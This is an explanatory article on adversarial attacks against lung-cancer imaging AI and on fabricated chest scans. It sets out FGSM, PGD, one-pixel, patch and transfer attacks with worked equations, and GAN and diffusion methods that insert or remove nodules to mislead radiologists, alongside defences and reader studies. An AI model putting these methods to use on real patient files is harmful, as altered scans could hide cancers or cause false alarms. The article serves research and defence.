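# Altered chest images in lung cancer diagnosis: how radiologists and AI classifiers are misled

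## How lung cancer is read from chest images, and two ways to alter them

Lung cancer kills more people worldwide than any other cancer. By the time it causes symptoms, surgeons can rarely remove all of it, so several countries now offer chest scans to people who feel well but have smoked heavily for decades. Radiologists, the doctors who read the scans, look for pulmonary nodules, which are small, roughly round spots in the lung. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. Software can also mark suspicious spots in these images or estimate the chance that a spot is cancer.

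Chest images are digital files, and someone who gains access to one can change it. One kind of change makes software give the wrong answer while the image looks the same to a person. Another adds a convincing tumour to a healthy lung or removes a real one. Researchers have made both kinds of change in experiments to test how they affect diagnoses by a radiologist, a model, or the two together.

### What the images record

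A chest X-ray sends a beam through the body once and records the shadow on a flat detector. Structures that lie along the same path overlap in the picture, so a rib or the heart can hide a nodule. Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the chest from many angles, and a computer works out what lies at each point inside. This produces a stack of thin cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. Low-dose CT, the version used for screening, gives a grainier image but exposes the patient to about 1.5 millisieverts of radiation, compared with roughly 8 for an ordinary diagnostic chest CT.

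Each small block of a CT scan, a voxel, holds one number: the radiodensity of the tissue there, meaning how strongly it weakens X-rays. The unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU), and the scale is linear:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Here μ is the measured weakening per unit of length. Water comes out at 0 and air at −1000, and a voxel half full of air and half full of watery tissue lands near −500. Healthy lung is mostly air, so it has a low value and looks dark. A solid nodule has a value near or above zero and looks bright, while a "ground-glass" nodule, which only partly fills the air spaces, falls in between and looks hazy. A reading between −40 and −120 HU inside a nodule indicates fat, which points to a benign growth, according to Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2025) in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, the nodule recommendation of the European Society of Thoracic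 Imaging. Every alteration of a CT scan is a change to these numbers.

### Why size and growth decide what happens next

A radiologist can rarely tell from one scan whether a small nodule is cancer. Spikes radiating from the nodule's edge raise suspicion, and certain patterns of calcium lower it. But radiologists often disagree about such features, so screening programmes rely first on size and then on growth.

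Under the European recommendation, a person whose solid nodule measures less than 6 mm and has no suspicious features returns for the next yearly scan. If the nodule measures between 6 and 8 mm, the next scan comes after six months, and if it measures between 8 and 10 mm, after three. At 10 mm or more, the patient goes straight to work-up, meaning further tests and possibly a biopsy. Other systems use different thresholds. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes the American scheme, Lung-RADS v2022, under which a solid nodule of 8 to just under 15 mm calls for another scan in three months. A patient with a 12 mm solid nodule would therefore have further tests right away under the European recommendation, but a repeat scan in three months under Lung-RADS.

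Growth matters because most lung tumours grow exponentially. Radiologists express the rate as a volume doubling time:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂ / V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes on two scans taken t days apart. Suppose a round nodule measures 12 mm now and 13 mm after 90 days. Its doubling time is about 260 days, slightly too slow to count as substantial growth under the European rule, which sets the limit at 250 days for a three-month interval. Had the second measurement been 14 mm, the doubling time would be about 135 days, and the patient would go to work-up. One millimetre decides the matter, yet two readers measuring the same nodule by hand can differ by up to 1.7 mm in either direction.

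Snoeckx and colleagues therefore prefer software that measures volume, though its precision is uncertain too. When 20 patients were scanned twice, getting off the table in between, the measured volumes varied by about 12% where the software had traced the whole nodule and by about 30% where it had not. A nodule that stays the same size for three months can also still be cancer. McCusker and colleagues cite a series of 76 cancers found by screening, of which only 7% had grown measurably in that time.

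Making a nodule look a few millimetres larger or smaller can therefore be enough to move a patient to a different branch of the protocol.

### What a lung cancer model takes in and puts out

The term "lung cancer AI" covers two different tasks, detection and classification. A detection model takes in the whole scan and returns the locations of possible nodules. A classification model typically takes in a small block of the scan around a known nodule, sometimes with facts such as the patient's age, and returns a probability that the nodule is malignant. Forte, Altmayer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Diagnosis of Lung Cancer* that most research had tackled one task or the other. A minority of systems perform both tasks in sequence or classify the patient directly from the full scan.

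When a detector passes nodules to a classifier, the classifier never receives the ones the detector misses. In an attack study, "the model failed" can therefore mean either that the detector missed a nodule or that the classifier gave a detected nodule too low a score.

An older kind of risk model uses no pixels. For the PanCan model, which guides the first scan in Australia's screening programme, the radiologist enters the nodule's size, type and location, whether it has spikes, and the patient's age, sex and family history, and a formula calculates the risk. Because a person supplies these inputs, invisible changes to the pixels don't affect the result, but a fake nodule does if the radiologist measures it. Snoeckx and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no screening guideline had included a deep learning risk model, although more than fifteen AI products for finding and measuring nodules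 were cleared for clinical use in Europe.

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a probability into an answer. Forte and colleagues pooled the results of six studies of deep learning on chest CT. The table applies those pooled results to a hypothetical 10,000 people, 100 of whom have lung cancer.

| | Cancer (100 people) | No cancer (9,900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports cancer | 93 true positives | 3,168 false positives |
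| Model reports no cancer | 7 false negatives | 6,732 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model reports, here 93 of 100, or 93%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free people whom it correctly clears, here 6,732 of 9,900, or 68%. Only about one in 35 of the positive reports is a real cancer, because so few people have the disease. Human readers have the same problem. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), an American trial of more than 53,000 people at high risk, 96.4% of the positive low-dose CT results were false positives. Screening with low-dose CT still cut deaths from lung cancer by a fifth compared with chest X-rays. In the first round, CT had a higher sensitivity than X-rays (93.8% against 73.5%) but a lower specificity (73.4% against 91.3%).

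A lower cut-off catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the model's performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with cancer than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The six studies together gave 0.90. An AUC near zero means that the model ranks nearly every person with cancer below every person without it. This rarely happens by accident, but attackers can cause it deliberately.

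### Changing the model's answer, or changing the evidence

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) misled a chest X-ray classifier in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The classifier detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) rather than cancer, but the same principle applies to cancer classifiers. On unaltered images, its AUC was 0.937 and its accuracy was 94.9%. The team then used the model's internal parameters to compute a tiny change to the pixels of each image, which reduced both figures to zero. The altered X-rays looked the same as the originals to the researchers, who did not test this with radiologists.

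Such a change is an imperceptible perturbation. It exploits the way a particular model turns pixels into a score but leaves the visible evidence intact, so a radiologist could still see a collapsed lung.

Content tampering changes the medical evidence in an image. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one image generator to fill a small region of a CT scan with cancerous tissue and another to fill it with healthy tissue. This let them add a nodule the patient did not have or remove one the patient did have. Anyone comparing the two versions would spot the change at once, but the radiologist has only one version, and nothing in it has to look wrong. The altered scans misled both radiologists and a screening model.

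It is better to sort attacks by whether they change what a competent reader would conclude about the patient than by whether a person can see them, because sorting by visibility gets some cases wrong. Finlayson and colleagues also pasted conspicuous patches onto their X-rays, which sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Such a patch is not evidence of disease, so it would not change a competent reader's conclusion.

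### One patient, two routes

Either kind of alteration can mislead a radiologist, though in different ways. A hypothetical patient, a 66-year-old former smoker, has a solid, cancerous 12 mm nodule in the upper right lung. On the unaltered scan, the radiologist finds the nodule, the model might put the probability of malignancy at 80%, and the patient gets either prompt tests or a repeat scan in three months.

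Suppose someone removes the 12 mm nodule from the file before anybody reads it. The altered image misleads the radiologist directly, so she sees clear lung and reports a negative result. The model finds nothing either, which reassures her, but its agreement adds almost no information because both have read the same false image. The next scan is a year away, or two years in the Australian programme's lowest risk category. If the tumour doubles in volume every 260 days, it will measure about 17 mm after one year and 23 mm after two. An earlier, genuine scan might save the patient, since a 12 mm nodule that vanishes without treatment ought to raise questions, but at a first screening there may be no such scan.

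In the indirect route, the attacker leaves the nodule in the image but perturbs the pixels so that the model's estimated probability of cancer drops from 80% to 5%. The radiologist can still see the 12 mm nodule, so nothing changes for the patient if she never consults the model. If she does consult it, the outcome depends on how much weight she gives the wrong estimate, and perhaps on whether she formed her own opinion first. Under the rules on nodule size, a solid 12 mm nodule warrants action whatever the model's estimate. With a 7 mm nodule, she would have less reason to overrule the model.

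A perturbation aimed at a detection model could cause harm that is harder to notice. If the software leaves the nodule unmarked, a tired radiologist who relies on the marks might scroll past it. Forte and colleagues note that radiologists already miss some cancers because they spend too little time on the relevant part of the image.

Both methods can also cause false alarms. An inserted 12 mm nodule could send a healthy person for further tests. A new scan before the biopsy would probably expose the fake, unless the attacker altered that scan too, but by then the patient would have lived with a suspected cancer for weeks. Mirsky and colleagues argue that fear alone could serve an attacker's purpose, for instance by making a political candidate withdraw. A perturbation could make a model classify a harmless nodule as malignant, but the radiologist could still check that result against the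 true image, which she can't do when the scan has been tampered with.

### Where the images come from, and what each kind of study can measure

Many of the experiments use two public collections. The LIDC-IDRI database holds 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. Four radiologists marked and rated the nodules on these scans, as Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*. The NLST archive holds 48,547 low-dose scans from the screening trial, along with clinical data on the participants.

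The LIDC-IDRI and NLST collections support different claims. In LIDC-IDRI, at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, and all four agreed on 928 of them. Clinical diagnoses exist for only 157 of the patients, according to *Multi-View Soft Attention-Based Model for the Classification of Lung Cancer-Associated Disabilities*. For most nodules, the label "malignant" therefore records what radiologists suspected, on a five-step scale. An attack that "turns a cancer benign" in this collection has often only moved a model's output away from those ratings. The NLST gives a firmer standard because it followed its participants for years and recorded who developed lung cancer.

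Each step in the two routes needs a different kind of study. Attacks run entirely on computers measure how often an alteration changes a model's output, but not how doctors would respond. Tests in which radiologists sort real images from synthetic ones measure whether experts can recognise a fabrication when told to look for it, which is easier than noticing one during normal work. Researchers have to give the same altered scans to radiologists and to a model to find out whether the direct route misleads both on the same case. They can test the last step of the indirect route without an altered image, by showing radiologists a genuine scan with deliberately wrong AI advice and counting how many change their minds. Only evidence from hospitals can show whether an attacker could reach the files through their networks. Tests of defences measure how many altered images a safeguard catches and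 how many genuine ones it flags by mistake.

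## Computer experiments: perturbations too small to see

To test a classifier against perturbations, a researcher needs only a trained model and a set of images with known labels. She computes a small change to each image and counts how many the model misclassifies. The main experiments on lung nodules and chest X-rays appeared between 2018 and 2023 and used research networks of that time, so their figures don't describe any product a hospital might buy today.

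### One step along the gradient

A model learns by reducing its loss, L, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label. During training, software calculates how L would change if each internal parameter moved a little, then adjusts all the parameters to lower L. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same method to calculate how L would change if each pixel became a little brighter, then adjusts the pixels to raise L.

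The list of those effects, one number per pixel, is the gradient, written ∇L. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), keeps only the sign of each number:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and ε is the amount each pixel's brightness changes. The attacker adds ε to a pixel if brightening it would raise the loss, and subtracts ε if brightening it would lower the loss.

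A very simple classifier shows why this can be enough. Suppose a model takes in a square of 64 × 64 pixels around a nodule, 4,096 pixels in all, with values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports cancer if the total is above zero. The weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01, and a certain benign nodule gets a score of −0.3. The attacker chooses ε = 0.01, one per cent of the full range from black to white. She brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so that all 4,096 small effects push the same way:

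change in score = ε × (sum of absolute weights) = 0.01 × 4,096 × 0.01 ≈ 0.41

The score rises from −0.3 to about +0.11, and the model now classifies the image as cancer. Reversing the sign of every change would lower the score of a malignant nodule by the same amount.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half of its effects would raise the score and the other half would lower it. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.01 × √4,096, or 0.0064, which is 64 times smaller than the shift from the computed pattern. A classifier can therefore work despite the ordinary noise in a low-dose scan and still fail on a much fainter pattern computed to mislead it.

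According to Finlayson and colleagues, the usual explanation for why the attack also works on deep networks is that these networks contain many linear pieces, though they are not linear as a whole.

### Repeating the step

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. In the linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so recalculating it would gain the attacker nothing. In a deep network it changes as the image changes, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

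xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here, t is the step number and α is the step size. The projection, Π, moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.020 and α = 0.005. Four upward steps bring it to 0.520. A fifth would bring it to 0.525, so the projection returns it to 0.520. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can move down again. However many steps the attacker takes, PGD moves no pixel further from its starting value than FGSM would with the same ε, but the overall pattern is usually much better tailored to the model. A classifier that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail against PGD.

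Whether a person can see the change depends mostly on ε. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, applied both methods to brain MRI scans. They could see no difference from the originals at ε = 0.01, small changes at 0.07, and obvious noise at 0.15. For CT, the size of the change that ε represents depends on how the software scales the scan. If it maps a range of 1,500 Hounsfield units onto the scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 equals 15 units, compared with the 1,000-unit difference between air and water.

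### One pixel, one patch, one pattern for every image

In a one-pixel attack, the attacker instead changes a single pixel by as much as she likes. She can find the pixel by trial and error, watching how the model's output changes, so she doesn't need the model's parameters. This would hardly ever work in the linear example, because turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by about 0.01, which is only enough to change the classification of nodules already on the borderline. A real network can be much more sensitive to a single pixel. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer (2020)* reports that changing one pixel was enough to make a classifier give wrong answers with high confidence.

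A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the model's output on many images. The attacker computes it by searching for a pattern that raises the model's average loss over a collection of images. It is usually less efficient than a pattern made for a single image, but the attacker can prepare it before the patient is scanned.

An adversarial patch works on the same principle but covers only a small area and is often obvious to a viewer, as *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* notes. Finlayson and colleagues trained their patch on all their training images, at varying positions and angles, so that it would work almost anywhere on any X-ray. It reduced the accuracy of their pneumothorax classifier from 94.9% to 0%, and a patch computed on a different model reduced it to 9.7%.

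As a control, the team also tried an ordinary patch, made from the image that the model had assigned most strongly to the target class. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but the AUC fell to 0.539, close to guessing. This can happen when healthy images far outnumber diseased ones, because a model that labels nearly everything healthy will be right most of the time. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a failure that matters a good deal in screening, where cancers are rare.

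### Attacking a model through a substitute

An attacker without access to a model's parameters can train a substitute on similar images, compute the perturbation using the substitute, and use the altered image against the original model. Researchers call this transfer, and it works to the extent that the two models have learned similar features.

The linear example shows roughly how similar the two models have to be. Suppose all the weights have a size of 0.01, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 90% of the pixels. Changes to those pixels move the target's score in the direction the attacker wants, and changes to the remaining 10% move it back. The net shift is 80% of the original, or 0.33, which is still enough to flip a score of −0.3. If the signs agree for only 70% of the pixels, the shift drops to 0.16 and the attack fails, unless the attacker doubles ε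 and accepts a more visible change.

Medical models may be unusually similar to one another. Finlayson and colleagues point out that developers built nearly all the most successful published ones by taking one of a few standard networks, pretrained on everyday photographs, and adjusting it to the medical task. Finlayson's team trained one of these networks, ResNet-50, to distinguish pneumothorax from "no finding" on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

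The attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero was a white-box attack, computed on the model's own parameters with 20 steps of PGD and ε = 0.02. The black-box version, computed on a substitute model, left an accuracy of 15.1%. The classifier's average confidence on the black-box images was 92.6%, not far below the 96.1% it had on clean images, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack. The same black-box method left an accuracy of 0.01% on photographs of the retina and 37.9% on photographs of skin lesions.

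The substitute in these tests had the same architecture as the target, though. Apostolidis and Papakostas use "black-box" only for attacks in which the attacker knows nothing about the model, and "grey-box" for those in which she knows its structure but not its parameters. By that definition, the 15.1% figure comes from a grey-box attack, and an attacker who had to guess the architecture might have been less successful.

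Apostolidis and Papakostas also showed that a mark added to protect an image can act as a perturbation, even though no model is used to compute it. They embedded digital watermarks, hidden codes that hospitals can use to show that an image is authentic, in CT scans that three networks had learned to sort into COVID-19 and not COVID-19. The watermarks lowered accuracy by almost 50%, and even the weakest one lowered the most fragile network's accuracy by 12.2%. The experiment did not involve cancer, and the strongest watermarks were visible.

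### The two experiments on lung nodules

Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, attacked three convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. The networks predicted whether lung nodules in images from a subset of the NLST were malignant. FGSM reduced their accuracy from 75.1%, 75.5% and 76% to 46.4%, 39.24% and 39.71%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

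Apostolidis and Papakostas later summarised this result as a fall of 36%. That figure is correct in percentage points for two of the networks, but the third lost only about 29 points. The three networks lost between 2.5 and 3 points under the one-pixel attack. One would expect a loss of that size if changing a single pixel can alter the classification only of nodules that were already borderline.

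The same team then combined several networks that had started training from different random values, and added altered images to the training set. Accuracy was 82.27% under FGSM and 81.43% under the one-pixel attack. Both figures are higher than any of the three original networks achieved on clean images, so part of the gain probably comes from combining networks, which often improves classification even without an attack. The protection also depends on whether the attacker computes the perturbation against the original networks or the defended group.

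In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022) used 2,600 nodules from LIDC-IDRI and trained a network called VGG16 to classify each one as malignant or not. The labels came from pathology reports where those existed and from the radiologists' consensus for the other patients, who are the majority in that collection.

The network was right in 75.4% of cases on clean images. Under PGD with ε = 0.004, its accuracy dropped to 25.6%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one step among the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary digital image.

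The attack by Joel and colleagues probably changed the CT classifier's answer on nearly every image, although accuracy fell by only about 50 points, from 75.4% to 25.6%. With only two possible answers, flipping every answer also corrects the model's mistakes, so accuracy would fall to 24.6% rather than zero. Their other two classifiers fit the same pattern. Flipping every answer would lower accuracy from 76.4% to 23.6% on breast X-rays, where they measured 23.9%, and from 93.6% to 6.4% on brain MRI scans, which matches their measurement.

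| Study | Disease and images | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Malignant lung nodules, CT | FGSM | 75.1%, 75.5%, 76% | 46.4%, 39.24%, 39.71% |
| Paul and colleagues | Malignant lung nodules, CT | One pixel | 75.1%, 75.5%, 76% | 72.15%, 73%, 73% |
| Joel and colleagues | Malignant lung nodules, CT | PGD, ε = 0.004 | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Pneumothorax, chest X-ray | PGD, ε = 0.02, white-box | 94.9% | 0% |
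| Finlayson and colleagues | Pneumothorax, chest X-ray | PGD, ε = 0.02, through a substitute | 94.9% | 15.1% |

The rows of the table are hard to compare because the studies differ in task, attack and ε. Accuracy also counts both missed cancers and false alarms as errors. An attacker who wants a tumour to go unnoticed cares only about sensitivity, which can't be determined from an accuracy of 25.6% alone.

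Joel and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which means training a model on both normal and altered images. They used PGD to alter half of the images in each training batch. This raised the lung CT model's accuracy on altered images by up to 42.9 percentage points, but it helped less as the attacks grew stronger. When they trained with very large perturbations, the model failed to learn the task and did badly even on clean images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance and often reduces accuracy somewhat.

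Joel and colleagues identified the 20% of images that needed the smallest perturbations to change the lung CT model's answer. When they excluded these, the model's accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose by 5.9 points. The model therefore often gets the most easily attacked nodules wrong even when nobody has altered the images, and the team suggests passing such images to a radiologist.

### Why medical classifiers give way so easily

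The attack that reduced the lung CT model's accuracy to 25.6% had much less effect on a classifier of everyday objects. Joel and colleagues ran it with the same ε on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%. A model that classifies handwritten digits was still 99% accurate.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack (2021)* reports that Ma and colleagues had earlier found medical images easier to attack than everyday ones, though the attacks were also easier to detect. One explanation, which Joel and colleagues repeat, is that a network designed for thousands of kinds of photograph has far more parameters than it needs to tell two kinds of nodule apart. After training, its loss tends to rise steeply around each medical image, so a small change to the image, in the right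 direction, changes the network's answer. In the linear example, this would correspond to larger weights.

Finlayson and colleagues also point out that radiographers position every patient in much the same way and use similar exposures. An attacker therefore doesn't have to allow for changes in angle and lighting, as she would with a road sign photographed from a moving car.

The evidence on network size is mixed. Computer Vision News (2020) concludes from Ma and colleagues' work that more complex networks can be more vulnerable even when they predict better. In the watermark experiments, however, the network with the fewest parameters was the weakest. The comparison with everyday images is also limited because CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 × 32 pixels. In the linear example, the shift grows with the number of pixels, so image size may explain part of the difference between medical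 and everyday models.

### A challenge to the chest X-ray results

By 2021, studies commonly reported that attacks on chest X-ray classifiers succeed nearly every time. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks (2018)* tested ten attacks on two networks, and the gradient-based ones succeeded 100% of the time. Ma and colleagues reported a success rate of over 99% for PGD. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies and argued that researchers had adopted methods designed for everyday photographs without asking whether they suit medicine.

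Their main objection is that diseases occur together. A photograph in a standard benchmark shows one main object, whereas a chest X-ray may show several equally important diseases. Suppose an X-ray shows both fluid around the lung and a mass, and a perturbation makes the model rank the fluid first instead of the mass. A test that checks only the top answer may count this as a successful attack, although both findings are real and the model still reports both.

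The labels are also uncertain. One large collection, CheXpert, has a separate label for findings that are neither clearly present nor clearly absent, and the people or programs that label different collections differ on which diseases are most probable. If two radiologists would read the original image differently, it is hard to say that a classifier is wrong when its answer changes on the altered image.

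The last objection concerns the threat model, meaning what a study assumes the attacker knows and can access. Only five of the 16 studies considered an attacker without full access to the model, though Ghamizi and colleagues consider full access to a particular hospital's system unrealistic. All 16 used a single collection of X-rays, and nine tested a single architecture.

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran a larger test with seven models and 18 findings, drawing 5,120 images at random from each collection. They used PGD with 25 steps and ε = 1/255, about 0.004. Instead of ordinary accuracy they measured how far the model's most probable findings overlap with the true ones:

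k-accuracy = (labels that appear in both the true top k and the predicted top k) / k

If the true top three are mass, fluid and collapse, and the model under attack gives fluid, collapse and pneumonia, its score for that image is 2/3.

The results varied widely. On the top finding alone, a model trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 13.78% under a direct attack, and one trained on CheXpert scored 1.62%. On the top three findings, they scored 21.41% and 6.28%. The highest score, 53.59%, came from a model trained and tested on PadChest, a Spanish collection. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of 100% success are far from true.

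Their data support a weaker conclusion. A model that names the right top finding in 14% of cases is still useless to a doctor. They also give no k-accuracy for unaltered images, so it's unclear how much of the inaccuracy the attack caused. A score of 100% may not be possible for the top three, because if an X-ray shows only one disease, the other two places in the "true" top three go to findings that are absent.

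Two results suggest that the attack was too weak. First, the models' top-1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as ε rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255. It should not have risen, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 4/255 can also change it by less. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few. Second, in the transfer tests, the model trained on all three collections together scored 4.78% when they computed the attack on that model, but only 2.25% to 2.53% when they computed it on others. Full knowledge of the target shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so some of the robustness they measured probably came from the attack's failure to find the best perturbation.

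Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when they aimed the attack at a specific kind of error. They steered each model towards findings that rarely occur with the disease it had originally ranked first, reasoning that confusing two unrelated diseases is riskier than confusing two that often occur together. The top-1 score of the ChestX-ray14 model fell from 13.78% to 2.69%, and the top-3 score of the combined model fell from 32.12% to 11.12%. However, how rarely two findings occur together is only a rough guide to harm. In lung cancer, the worst mistake is usually to leave a nodule or mass off the list, whatever the model reports instead.

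The critique shows that no single percentage can describe how vulnerable chest X-ray AI is, because the figure changes with the training images, the architecture and the scoring method. But it gives no good reason to think the classifiers were safe.

### What is known about newer models

Few studies have perturbed current lung CT models. The two nodule experiments tested types of network that were already standard around 2020, and much of the later research deals with chest X-rays. Some of that research also uses methods other than plain pixel noise. For example, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images (2026)* produces the altered X-rays with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. None of the accuracy figures above comes from a commercial product or from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text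 together.

The closest evidence on a current lung model comes from an audit, not an attack. Sybil, a model for low-dose CT, takes in a whole scan and estimates the patient's risk of lung cancer over the next six years. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, used a diffusion model to remove nodules from real scans or insert new ones, and recorded how the risk score changed. Their working hypothesis was that the score comes close to a simple sum:

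score ≈ background + (effect of each nodule) + (effect of each pair of nodules)

They report that Sybil does behave roughly like this and often separates malignant from benign nodules much as an expert would. But they found that its score depended on where in the lung a nodule lay, and that it reacted to a degree they call dangerous to image artefacts with no medical meaning.

An artefact that raises the score works like an accidental perturbation because it changes the model's answer without being evidence of disease. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction (2025)* cites a similar weakness in Sybil, whose score can shift with two settings that hospitals choose for ordinary reasons: the thickness of the CT slices and the reconstruction kernel, which makes an image sharper or smoother.

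These findings make it plausible that a deliberate perturbation would mislead Sybil, but they don't show that it would. Sobieski and colleagues tried to produce only scans that look real, whereas FGSM and PGD create patterns that no scanner would produce. A model may behave quite differently on those patterns.

### Would the same attacks work in a hospital?

Joel and colleagues attacked a network designed for two-dimensional images, but newer models take in a volume. Sybil uses the whole scan, and another model in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening (2025)* uses a block around the nodule. If an attacker altered a single slice, the neighbouring slices would still show the nodule unaltered.

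The third dimension may help an attacker who can alter the whole stack. A block of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels has 64 times as many values to change as the square in the linear example. Even if each weight were eight times smaller, the same ε would move the score eight times as far. Results on flat images therefore can't be assumed to hold for volumes, but a volume's larger size doesn't by itself protect the model. Detection models are vulnerable too. *No Surprises (2020)* used PGD to find noise that made a nodule detector for low-dose CT miss nodules or mark false ones.

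Access to the model and access to the image are separate questions. Ghamizi and colleagues are probably right that few attackers could obtain the parameters of a hospital's own system. Sybil is an exception because the model and its code are free to download, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack against a hospital that used it unchanged. If a product's maker keeps the parameters secret, the attacker would need a substitute model, and the results of Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the attack's success would vary a lot by task.

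An attacker would also have to change the patient's file before the software processes it. Someone who can do that could also insert or remove a nodule, but a perturbation is almost invisible. However, hospital software might accidentally weaken the perturbation by rescaling or smoothing the scan, a step most of these experiments left out.

Few of the experiments involved human readers, and a small ε is only indirect evidence that a radiologist would not notice the change. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker could also perturb only images on which specialists would disagree. Even an expert who reviews such a case afterwards may be unable to say that the model's answer was wrong. In lung screening, the image might show a small nodule with a slightly irregular edge, which one radiologist would call suspicious and another would not.

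## Reader tests: can radiologists tell real images from fabricated ones?

Radiologists can check a perturbed image themselves, but their only protection against a fabricated one is noticing that something is wrong. Since 2017, several teams have tested whether radiologists can spot fabricated images, mostly with a visual Turing test, in which experts label images as real or synthetic.

Most of these teams made synthetic images to train classifiers, because scans of rarer kinds of nodule are scarce, and asked radiologists to check the quality. They weren't studying attacks, but an attacker could also use an image that passes such a check.

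### Two ways to make an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes in an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017), in *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?*, used a GAN to make lung nodules, which by their account nobody had done before. The two networks compete over one quantity:

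V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator classifies every image correctly and with certainty, both logarithms are zero and V is at its maximum of 0. If it can only guess, it returns 0.5 for every image, and V drops to 2 × ln 0.5, or about −1.39. When the discriminator detects a flaw in the fabricated images, such as an edge that is too sharp, the next adjustments to the generator tend to remove it.

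V measures only how real the images look to one network. It doesn't require a nodule to make medical sense, and Chuquicusma and colleagues acknowledge that a single generated nodule could mix benign and malignant features. Later GANs, such as CT-GAN, can also alter part of a real image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes a real image with random noise:

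noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 over many steps, until almost nothing of the original image remains. The network takes the noisy image and estimates the noise in it. Suppose a = 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5, and the noise at that pixel is −1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −1, reversing the calculation recovers the original value, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it estimates −0.9, the result is 0.425. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

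*Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (Kannan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to put nodules into healthy CT scans. The software takes a scan, an outline copied from a real nodule, the type of nodule wanted, and the range of Hounsfield values the nodule should contain. It starts from noise only inside the outline and restores the surrounding lung from the original scan after every step, so nearly everything in the finished scan comes from a real patient.

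Ordinary training tends to produce nodules that are too smooth, because the average is the best prediction for an uncertain value. This matters most for ground-glass nodules, whose texture is subtle. The team therefore added a penalty for any difference in the spread of values between a generated nodule and a real one. Their method also works with the full scan, whereas LeFusion, an earlier diffusion method, could fill only small blocks of about 64 × 64 × 32 voxels.

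### What "fooled in 100% of experiments" means

Chuquicusma and colleagues trained their GAN on 1,145 nodules from LIDC-IDRI. They selected the best generated nodules, smoothed all the images with a noise filter, and arranged them in 18 grids of 36. Six grids contained only real nodules, and the other 12 contained generated ones, alone or mixed with real ones. Two radiologists, with 13 and 4 years of experience, knew that a grid might be all real, all generated or mixed.

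The test conditions made the fakes harder to detect. Each picture was a single slice of 56 × 56 pixels that showed hardly any lung around the nodule. The filter also removed fine grain, which later work identified as one of the clues that reveal synthetic images.

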